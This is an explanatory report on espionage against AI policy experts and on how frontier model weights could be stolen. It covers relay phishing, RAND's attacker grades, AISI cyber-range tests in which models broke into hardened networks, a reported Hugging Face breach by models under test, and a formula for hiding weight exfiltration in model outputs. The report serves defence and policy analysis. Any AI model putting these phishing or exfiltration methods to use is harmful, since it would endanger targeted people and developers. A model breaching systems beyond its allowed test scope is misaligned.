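In February 2026 an AI policy analyst at an American think tank received an email that appeared to come from a senior Anthropic employee. It asked for feedback on the military's use of Claude, which was then being publicly debated. Proofpoint's *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026) attributes the email to a China-aligned group that the firm calls TA419.

The group tried again from 8 July, emailing AI policy experts in the name of Lynne Parker, a former principal deputy director of the White House science office, and later Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert. The emails invited people to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on export controls for AI.

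These first emails contained nothing malicious for a security filter to detect. Help Net Security's *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts* explains that the hackers sent a link only to people who had replied and so begun a conversation with the supposed sender. The link led to what looked like a shared Microsoft OneDrive folder with a fake sign-in window.

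The sign-in window was relay phishing. One-time codes fail against it because a code shows only that the person signing in has the right phone or app at that moment, not which page they typed it into. The attackers' server passes the victim's details to Microsoft while the code is still valid, and Microsoft opens a session with that server instead of the victim's browser.

TA419 had added software features that showed the hackers how far each victim had got and automatically accepted the offer to stay signed in, so that the stolen session would last longer. Help Net Security reports that the relayed sign-in would also meet the extra conditions an organisation can set for its users' accounts. Proofpoint recommended phishing-resistant sign-in methods, such as passkeys.

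Proofpoint told Reuters that fewer than ten people at a handful of organisations were targets in July. It declined to name them, but Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official who now heads a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He said that the email from "Parker" had "felt slightly, nebulously off". He asked other people in the field and realised that the sender was an impostor. Parker herself knew of two people who had received messages in her name.

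Engler had roughly followed Proofpoint's advice to check an unexpected message through a separate channel. Reporters can more easily find people who notice an attempt than people who don't, so his case gives little idea of how often such attempts succeed. None of the press reports names anyone whose account TA419 entered.

Proofpoint said that the choice of targets suggested "an intelligence interest in U.S. policymaking rather than technology theft alone", which leaves open the possibility that theft was also an aim. But the experts worked on AI regulation, export controls and national strategy, and a government facing American export controls has obvious reasons to read their email. ITPro's *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* reports that Proofpoint regards these targets as an extension of TA419's earlier interest in defence, energy and foreign policy.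 In a similar campaign two years earlier, another group approached people working on AI itself, including OpenAI employees.

The attribution to China is plausible but hard for outsiders to test. Proofpoint based it on the malicious software, the servers and the choice of targets, which matched China's intelligence priorities. The reasoning risks being circular if analysts use the targets to help identify the attacker and then use the attacker's identity to explain the targets. Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* notes that this was also the first public report on TA419, so there was no earlier work by other researchers to compare it with. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Beijing has long denied carrying out cyber-espionage.

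AI policy analysts at think tanks have no access to model weights, but they correspond with people at AI companies and in government. Someone who controls an analyst's account can write to those people from a genuine address. Laundry Bear used its victims' accounts in this way. It is only a guess that TA419 would have done the same.

### A paid approach to a committee aide

Spies can also offer to pay for information. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) reproduces a New York Times article of 9 May 2026 about a man who called himself Chris Chen and claimed to be a business consultant in Singapore. The previous winter, he had contacted an aide on the committee, which investigates threats from China. He said the aide could earn $10,000 or more for a phone call every other week about the committee's work and American foreign policy, and repeatedly promised $2,000 in advance.

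The aide reported the offer to his bosses, who soon concluded that Chen was probably a Chinese intelligence officer or contractor. The aide then wrote back, pretending to be interested, which gave the committee a record of Chen's questions. Chen asked about the Trump administration's plans for Venezuela after the American military operation there in January, and about how people close to power judged China's promise to buy soybeans. He also asked whether Washington had a "plan B" if China tightened its controls on rare-earth minerals again.

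Chen's questions show why a spy service might want to recruit an aide as well as read officials' email. An aide can explain what colleagues think, or what they would do in a situation nobody has written about yet. The price was not especially high compared with that of stolen email. American prosecutors allege that the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged about $10,000 for its cheapest stolen inboxes.

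The article gives no proof of who employed Chen. A committee that looks for Chinese intelligence operations judged it likely that he worked for Chinese intelligence. His questions, his eagerness to pay and his false identity make this believable. In an earlier case, in 2025, someone posing as the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, emailed government agencies and other institutions to ask about possible sanctions on China. Investigators linked those emails to hackers with ties to the Ministry of State Security.

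Technical security would not have stopped Chen, because an aide who agrees to talk can pass on what he knows without breaking into anything. This attempt failed because the aide spoke up and his employer took him seriously. As in the Engler case, the public mostly learns about approaches that failed, and nobody outside the intelligence services knows how many people accept them.

### How the attackers seem to choose their targets

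The best-supported reason for targeting these people is their role. Chen asked a committee aide about the committee's work, and TA419 wrote to AI policy experts about AI policy. Neither method required the target to hold high office. Engler had already left the White House when TA419 targeted him. Former officials could be attractive targets because they may keep useful contacts and knowledge after losing the protection of a government network, although no evidence shows that TA419 chose Engler for this reason.

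Attackers also seem to value contacts. Laundry Bear took whole address directories, which gave it the names and addresses of a victim's colleagues. The agencies think the group "likely" picked organisations by hand and found individual addresses in commercial databases, public sources and data it had already stolen. They infer this partly from the pattern of victims. They are more confident that Russian groups increasingly attack Ukrainians first, both to get information and to test methods before using them elsewhere.

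Some attackers target people who are travelling or planning a trip. In the summer of 2026, Microsoft reported that APT29 had spent months hijacking Wi-Fi networks at hotels and conference centres to steal passwords. Laundry Bear had earlier set up a relay phishing page imitating the registration site for a European defence and security summit. The purpose of the copied London hotel website is less certain, but Sekoia thinks the hackers may have wanted to target diplomats and prominent guests. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, reportedly stayed at the hotel in October, but Antoniuk writes that researchers found no evidence that he was a target.

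Spies may also prefer personal devices because official security staff don't manage them, but the evidence for this is thin. CERT-FR (2025), the French government's computer emergency team, says smartphones attract attackers because they are widely used and hold a lot of data, which applies to official phones too. The attackers in Sekoia's report took WhatsApp and Telegram messages, which people often keep on private phones, but Sekoia did not identify the phones' owners. An official's outdated phone would have been vulnerable whether it was personal or government-issued.

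The hackers in the same campaign may not have chosen individuals in advance. The earlier Mongolian operation collected cookies only for particular websites, whereas this one took every cookie in the browser. Sekoia could not tell whether the hackers were targeting visitors to certain sites or stealing data from as many phones as possible to search later. One compromised site belonged to an Australian medical clinic with no obvious strategic value. Sekoia suspects, with low confidence, that the hackers used sites like that to reach specific people.

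## How the capability of state attackers is graded

The attacks on officials range from guessing passwords to using a contractor's worldwide network of hijacked devices, and defences that stop password guessing may do nothing against such a network. A developer deciding how well to protect its model weights therefore needs a way to compare attackers. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five grades of attacker by operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5).

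### Five grades of attacker

RAND describes each grade as a team with a certain size, budget, amount of time and starting position. An operation falls into a grade if it is about as capable as that team or somewhat less so.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
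| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or the insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as legal cover and interception of communications |
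| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State powers, plus infrastructure and access built up over decades |

Infrastructure here means the servers, hijacked devices and attack software that a group already controls. The professions in OC4 and OC5 cover recruiting human sources and breaking into buildings as well as hacking.

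RAND grades individual operations rather than countries. It puts a capable group's untargeted or low-priority attacks in OC2, even if the group could do much more. It estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. According to leaked documents cited by RAND, American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. That fits the OC4 estimate, although the count does not show how large each operation was. OC5 operations are rare because they are so expensive. One at the $1 billion limit would take a large share of the US Defense Department's budget for cyber operations, which was at least $3.7 billion in 2020, even if the spending was spread over several years.

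The grades simplify a great deal. RAND calls them thresholds along a continuum, and an attacker can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For example, the Russian group Laundry Bear read mailboxes through a zero-day but probably lacked advanced technical knowledge. OC3 also includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, which are very different threats, because RAND thinks defending against either costs about the same. Each grade includes the abilities of those below it, so a state running an OC4 operation may also have an insider.

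### Five levels of protection

RAND defines each security level by which attackers it can stop. A system at SL1 can probably stop OC1 attackers, a system at SL2 can probably stop most OC2 attackers, and so on. The definitions are less certain at the higher levels, and an SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

For each level, RAND also lists the minimum measures it thinks a developer would need. SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as installing updates and using two-step sign-in. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, not staff laptops, and outside experts review the company's security. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level. SL3 adds an insider threat programme and lets authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult.

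SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. SL5 requires storing the weights on a completely isolated network, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight, so an attacker who defeats one layer still faces the others.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but were deeply divided about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so implementing every SL4 measure does not prove that a company can stop an OC4 attack.

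### Thirty-eight ways towards the weights

An attack vector is a method an attacker can use to get closer to a target. RAND lists 38 that could help someone steal model weights, in nine categories. RAND included a method if it found evidence that attackers had used the method successfully, if several experts said they knew of secret cases, or if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely to work.

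Experts then helped score each method for each grade of attacker. Scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives one example from each category.

| Category and number of methods | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
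| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Deceiving staff, for example by phishing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Obtaining a secret key on which it depends | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Methods specific to AI (5) | Finding a flaw in machine-learning software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
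| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Compromising equipment or services the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Getting an agent hired by the company | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a company that installs every software update may still hire a spy. Some physical attacks are also cheaper than they sound. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

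The AI-specific methods on RAND's list include distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the target model's outputs. This copies some of the target's abilities without its weights.

Nine methods score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for at least one of the two state grades, although RAND puts the number at eight in its text. They include armed break-ins, placing an agent in a job and reading data from the signals that equipment gives off. A company that has prepared only for criminals could easily have no defence against any of them. States can also succeed with ordinary methods, since phishing and exploiting flaws that already have a patch both score 5 at OC4.

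RAND used the scores to decide which level each measure belonged at. A defence against a method starts at the lowest level whose attacker scores above 1 for that method. For example, only an OC5 attacker scores above 1 for a military takeover, so under this rule defences against a takeover would start at SL5. RAND then adjusted the levels in further discussions with the experts.

### What a score means

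As an example, RAND's announcement of the study cited flaws in the machine-learning software that developers use to train and run their models. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and using such a flaw, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. The full scores give an OC2 attacker a 20–40% chance, and OC3 and OC4 attackers a 60–80% chance.

For these numbers, RAND asked the experts to consider a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attackers closer to the weights, even when several steps remain, so the numbers do not give the chance of stealing a model. If a theft took three independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it would succeed only about half the time. A company with better protection than SL1 should also do better than the numbers suggest.

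A score of 1 doesn't mean that a company can ignore a method, because the score is for one attempt and a company may face many. If ten independent attempts each had a 15% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 80%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a company that fixes a flaw after one attack is also safer against the next.

RAND is not entirely clear about which attacker's chances its scores estimate. In a note to the scores, it refers to an "arbitrary" attacker within a grade, but in the accompanying explanation it says the scores represent the most capable one. The difference could be large for OC3, which includes both gangs and lone employees.

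The scores are judgements, not success rates measured by running each attack many times. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 who worked at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Most commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. It then showed them revised scores and held workshops where they could argue with each other. Some gave ranges or opinions in words, so each published score is a rough centre of their views, not an exact average. RAND discarded claims that contradicted known cases, such as a claim that a type of attacker could not do something it had already done.

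The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state grades. They also agreed that the methods specific to AI were highly uncertain. Both problems affect the estimate that a leading state has a more than 80% chance of exploiting a flaw in machine-learning software. It is easy to believe that such a state has a far better chance than an amateur, but there is little reason to trust the exact figure.

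### Grading four recorded attacks

The grades below apply RAND's definitions loosely to the attacks on officials. They are an interpretation of the public record and do not come from RAND or the investigators. Each attack receives the lowest grade that seems sufficient to carry it out, because outsiders can see what the hackers did but rarely how many people or how much money they had.

TA419's attempts to phish AI policy experts required the least capability, probably OC2. One capable person with a few weeks and some rented servers could have written the emails and run the fake sign-in page. The group chose its targets carefully and came back after several months, so it may well have been more than one person, but nothing in the public account required a big team.

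The phone campaign that Sekoia linked to APT29 looks more like OC3. Every flaw the hackers used had a fix, and they seem to have bought part of the attack code. Still, they had to compromise or copy a range of websites, take over a tracking script and keep attacks working against several kinds of phone. A team of about ten professionals could plausibly do that in several months.

Salt Typhoon's intrusions into telephone companies fit OC4, although the hackers mostly got in through publicly known flaws. RAND estimates that even an amateur has a 40–60% chance of using a flaw that already has a patch to get closer to a poorly defended company's weights. The intrusions earn the higher grade because of their scale: the hackers entered several large networks, probably stayed in some for years, and sorted through enormous numbers of call records to find officials worth listening to.

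The hardest case to grade is Storm-0558, which read government mailboxes by forging Microsoft's sign-in tokens. It needed one of Microsoft's secret keys, and RAND gives an OC4 attacker only a 20–40% chance of obtaining such a key and an OC5 attacker 40–60%. OC4 still seems the best grade, because states make many attempts and an operation with a one-in-three chance will sometimes succeed. An OC5 operation remains possible, since Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got the key.

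None of the four clearly required OC5, and a team no larger than a criminal gang could have carried out two of them. The prices that i-Soon, a hacking-for-hire contractor, allegedly charged per inbox also suggest a lower grade, since they are much closer to the budget of OC2 than to that of OC4. But a contractor can spread the cost of its tools over many customers, so its price for one inbox understates what it would cost a newcomer to do the same.

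### Why the record may mislead

All of these cases were discovered. The most skilled operations should be the hardest to detect, so the public record probably contains too few of them. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. Outsiders cannot check this, and people who work in security may have reasons to stress the danger. But the claim fits the fact that several of the public cases went unnoticed for years.

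States also have little reason to risk a zero-day to get into an official's mailbox if phishing will work, but they might risk one to steal model weights behind several layers of protection.

States may use expensive tools before they have exhausted cheaper ones, because much of the cost lies in developing an attack, and a service that already has one can reuse it cheaply. For this reason, RAND warns against estimating security from the market price of a flaw. If a flaw in the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop, the expense may be a serious obstacle for a gang, but a state may already have several such flaws.

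### What AI has changed

RAND published its scores in May 2024, when AI models were much worse at hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic attributed an espionage campaign to the Chinese state. It said its Claude model did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only at a few important decisions. Only a small number of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check its results.

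The campaign mostly used ordinary hacking tools that anyone could obtain. It was new mainly because a few people could direct work that would otherwise have needed a larger team. RAND grades attackers partly by how many people they have, and here AI replaced some of those people. The evidence for this comes largely from Anthropic itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since provided more systematic evidence by building simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and having models try to break into them. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test. Zero Energy represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers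 did not plant any route for an attacker to find. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The models started with a connection to the network but no password for it. They had to obtain a scrambled form of the administrator's password, which would give them control of the research department's Windows machines. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they tested hypotheses about the defences and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, presumably in one particularly quick run.

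Those costs and times fall within RAND's limits for an amateur, which makes the result striking. However, the test differed from a real attack in several ways that made it easier:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them.
- One of Windows' protections for stored passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
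- A mistake in the setup of a router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines.

The network also had no real users or cloud services, which most companies have. Their absence could make the test easier or harder than a real attack. For example, real users make mistakes that an intruder can exploit. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or a human partner might improve the models' results. That is a reasonable claim about what the models can do, but the findings don't set a minimum for their success against a real company, because the test had no defenders.

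Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the simulated network's defences, took a similar view. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He wrote in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

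Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Microsoft found hackers linked to China and North Korea, including Salt Typhoon, using ARTEX, a free tool that uses a language model to carry out attacks largely on its own. The EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, reportedly found the same tool in an attack on the European Commission, which the Commission first detected in October 2026. Anyone can use a free tool, so its presence is poor evidence of who attacked the Commission.

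Canada disclosed on 30 November that attackers apparently using AI had got into government networks, and that a breach had affected the foreign ministry's export permit system. Britain's prime minister said the same day that AI tools had enabled an attack on the welfare and pensions department. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) notes that Canada did not identify the attackers or link them to the other incidents. States may or may not have carried out these attacks. The Canadian government said many of the methods and flaws were well known and AI mainly helped attackers find and use them faster.

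### Whether the 2024 grades still hold

RAND's definitions of the grades remain more reliable than its scores. Each definition compares an attacker with a team of a certain size and skill, so an individual whose AI does the work of ten experienced hackers can count as OC3. RAND's examples are already less reliable, because they place hobbyists under OC1 and individual professionals under OC2. The budgets are also less reliable if $168 can buy work that once took skilled people much longer.

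Later work has kept the definitions. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard designed to stop the OC5 team of 1,000 people. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect the ideas behind AI models, reproduces all five definitions unchanged. This continued use is weak evidence that the definitions still fit, since the RAND study relied on a workshop of 20 experts in May 2025, before Anthropic's report and AISI's 2026 results.

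The scores are more doubtful. RAND said that they described feasibility at the time, and it marked seven methods as likely to change very rapidly: phishing and other deception, password guessing and the five methods specific to AI. It did not mark finding zero-days or extending access inside a network, although the models in AISI's test had to do something very like the latter. In 2024 RAND gave an amateur a score of 2, or 20–40%, for extending access. AISI's test does not supply a new figure, because its simulated company had no ability to respond to an intrusion and even RAND's SL1 company has some. But the old figure now looks low for an amateur who could get a comparable model without its safeguards.

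If the least capable attackers' scores rise, some protections need to start at a lower security level. RAND gave amateurs a score of 1 for finding a zero-day, so under its rule the defences against that method start at SL2. If the score were 2, they would start at SL1.

AI probably changes the top of the scale less. It can do the work of many hackers, but it does not provide legal cover, access to a country's telephone networks or an agent inside a company. States already have these and can use AI as well. They might run many more OC4 operations with the same staff, and skilled teams could then start to pursue targets that used to be too unimportant. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix their flaws first, but this only helps if they install the fixes quickly. Haigh advises dealing with vulnerabilities in internet-connected systems within hours. The owners of the phones and routers in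 the recorded attacks were far slower.

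## How model weights could be stolen and what a thief would gain

Attacks on officials are on record, but Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light since. Judging how a theft would happen therefore means reasoning from how developers store and use the weights, with some help from research on copying them. A theft may also not be worth the trouble, since anyone can download strong models for free and there are cheaper ways to imitate the others.

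### The public record

Some accusations that sound like claims of weight theft are about distillation, which requires no break-in. In a joint report of 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". In this debate, extraction usually means distillation, but the report has a classified annex, so the committees may know more than they published.

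Weights have leaked in less serious incidents. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Both developers had given the weights to outsiders, so these leaks are little evidence of how hard a break-in would be.

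On 30 September 2026, Congressman Ro Khanna wrote to five AI companies to ask about known attempts to steal their models. None appears to have answered publicly. Even full answers would cover only attempts the companies had noticed.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because intruders can stay hidden. They did so for weeks at Microsoft and perhaps for years in American telephone networks. AI companies also don't always know at once what is leaving their own systems. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, disclosed a break-in five days before OpenAI said that its own models had done it during a test.

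A company that discovers a theft may not have to tell the public. Bengio and colleagues mention incident-reporting rules in California and the EU, but a report to a regulator can stay confidential. The company also has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

Some evidence points the other way. Researchers are developing ways to tell whether one model descends from another, so a company that sold a stolen model as its own would risk exposure, though an intelligence service that used one quietly would not. Anthropic's filing for its share offering in October 2026 is also slightly reassuring. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company warned of states, insiders and people hired under false identities who could get at its models. Investors can sue a company that describes something as only a risk when it has already happened, so Anthropic probably knew of no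 serious theft when it filed.

### Four stages of a theft

A thief working over a network first has to reach a machine that holds a copy of the weights. A developer may have copies on the machines that train the model, on those that run it for customers and in backups, perhaps in several data centres. The thief needs to reach only the least protected copy, and searching for a less secure copy is among the methods that RAND scored highest for state attackers. The most useful control at this stage is to limit the number of copies and the number of people and programs that can reach them.

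The thief then needs the weights in readable form. If the developer encrypts the files, a copy is useless without the secret key. But chips have to calculate with the unencrypted weights, so an ordinary server holds them in that form while the model runs, and an intruder who controls the server can read them. Keeping the keys secure therefore protects only stored copies. Protecting weights in use takes special hardware, which *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes to develop. It describes securing weights against the most capable attackers as "one of the hardest problems in AI security".

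Next, the thief has to move the weights out unnoticed. The developer can limit how much data leaves the network and check outgoing traffic for anything unusual. Because the files are large, this may slow the copying enough for someone to detect it in time. Neither measure stops a person who can carry the weights out on a storage device.

Finally, the thief has to run the model, a step over which the developer has almost no control. American export controls on advanced chips limit China's computing capacity, but how much a thief needs depends on the purpose. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which usually come in a single server, together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, just enough to hold a model of one trillion parameters (individual weights) at one byte each. A team of hackers could do a lot with a few such servers, but a company that wanted to sell the model to millions of customers would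 need far more.

### How long the copying would take

A model of one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Sending that takes about 2.2 hours at one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or about 93 days at one megabit (a million bits) a second. Real models can be larger. The open model Kimi K3, made by the Beijing company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*.

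A thief could save time by compressing the weights first. A study published in January 2026 reported sixteen-fold compression with little loss of ability, but it started from weights stored at two bytes each, and developers can already store them at one. The study's compressed weights took up 1.15 bits per parameter, about a seventh of a byte. Dividing the times above by sixteen, which gives about 8 minutes and 6 days, therefore overstates the gain.

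| What the thief sends | Size | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters at one byte each | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits each | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each | 2.8 terabytes | 6.2 hours | 259 days |
| The same model at 1.15 bits each | 403 gigabytes | 54 minutes | 37 days |

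Compression hardly matters at the faster speed, because an intruder would finish copying even the largest file in the table before the next morning. It matters a great deal at the slower speed, because an intruder who needs 93 days might well be caught, while one who needs 13 has a much better chance of finishing undetected.

### What the compression study tested

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues replaced a model's weights with much cruder approximations than developers normally use, then repaired some of the damage with further training. Developers already compress models two- or fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately. A thief could wait and do the further training after the theft.

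Their best result came from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is closer to fourteen-fold compression than sixteen-fold, and retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the amount used to train it originally. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. Random weights given the same retraining scored 25.6%, about as well as guessing, so the retraining alone cannot explain the result. Most of the model's ability must have survived in the compressed weights.

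Qwen2-7B, a larger model with about seven billion parameters, did worse. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when the researchers compressed it to 1.52 bits per parameter, and it lost five points even at 3.01 bits. It received only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, which may explain part of the difference.

The paper also suggests that a 70-billion-parameter model might tolerate 160-fold compression. The researchers measured how closely that model's compressed weights matched the originals, but did not test how well the compressed model performed. The paper's claim of "well over" sixteen-fold compression with minimal trade-offs therefore goes beyond what its performance tests showed.

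A trillion-parameter model is more than 600 times the size of the one that gave the best result, and nobody has published a similar test at that scale. MMLU is also easy by current standards. Compression might hurt performance on difficult work, such as finding software flaws, more than on multiple-choice questions. That would be a serious problem for a thief, because the main reason to steal a frontier model is its lead in such work.

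### Limiting what can leave

A developer can limit outgoing traffic to roughly what its customers need. Brown and colleagues modelled a theft under such a limit. They assumed that the thief had already got into a server and could read the weights, but could send data out only by hiding it in the model's answers to fake customer accounts. The number of days needed is then

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

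where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each customer receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a probability p of noticing the theft on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing is (1 − p)^T.

The researchers used a model of 1.8 trillion parameters at two bytes each, up to 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. They assumed 32-fold compression, which is more than their own tests support without a clear loss of ability. The table below keeps their other figures but uses 1.15 bits per parameter and adds a second detection rate. At the paper's rate of 0.1% a day, an intruder would stay hidden for almost three years on average, as some intruders in the telephone networks may have. At 2% a day, the average is about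 seven weeks, which is closer to the time intruders stayed hidden in the two attacks on Microsoft.

| What each customer receives per day | Time without compression | Time with compression | Chance of finishing with compression, at 0.1% detection a day | The same, at 2% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 431 days | 65% | 0.02% |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 8.5 days | 99% | 84% |
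| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 10 hours | Over 99.9% | 99% |

For a service that sends only text, a strict bandwidth limit combined with reasonably good detection would almost certainly stop this kind of theft. The limit gives much less protection if the service also sends images or speech, which need far more bandwidth. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce images and speech, so that the language model's servers need only enough bandwidth for text.

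These figures are rough, and some assumptions favour the thief. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation. With that many accounts instead of 200,000, each theft in the table would take about eight times as long. The formula also ignores the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which security staff might notice.

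Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. How well such a limit works depends on the rate the developer chooses and the security of the controls that enforce it. If the limit is set in software, an intruder who gains permission to change the setting could raise the limit. The hardware limits in RAND's SL4 would be harder to bypass.

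Brown and colleagues also tried three defences that alter the weights themselves:

- Extra training made the weights harder to compress, but only by about 3 to 10%.
- Regularly rearranging the weights, in a way that leaves the model's answers unchanged, should prevent a thief from combining pieces copied at different times. However, the researchers found a way to undo this for a single layer of a model without much computing. Recovering a whole model was much harder.
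- A hidden watermark recorded when and where someone had taken a copy. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, although the researchers did not test it against deliberate attempts at removal.

They considered the watermark the most promising because it is cheap and fairly robust. It could help a developer prove that a model was stolen and identify the machine it came from, but it cannot prevent a theft. Mistral said the copy leaked in 2024 carried a watermark.

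### Cheaper ways to get a strong model

A state or company may be able to get most of what it wants without stealing weights. The simplest way is to download an open model. HaystackID reports that Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 and claimed that the model could compete with Anthropic's newest releases. Independent comparisons also show open models close behind the leading closed ones. Bengio and colleagues estimated the lag at less than a year, and newer estimates put it at about four months.

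A stolen model also goes out of date, since the thief does not receive the developer's later improvements. RAND allows a year for an OC4 operation. If spies spent that year stealing a particular released model, free models might overtake it before they finished. Their best chance would be to gain lasting access to a developer's network and take the newest model. Chinese hackers have sought this kind of access elsewhere.

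Distillation is another alternative, and The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* notes that it often costs much less than developing a model independently. AI companies distil their own large models to make smaller ones, but their terms of use forbid customers from doing this to build a rival. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of campaigns in which fraudulent accounts had 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to the American developers, one campaign redirected half its traffic to a new model within a day of the model's release. A distiller can therefore keep up with new releases, unlike someone who has stolen a single copy of a model.

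Developers can resist distillation. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic said it had banned accounts and blocked particular organisations' addresses. Its models also summarise their reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes their answers less useful for training. But some developers buy records of other people's conversations with American models. The American developer has little chance of detecting this, because the original users did nothing suspicious.

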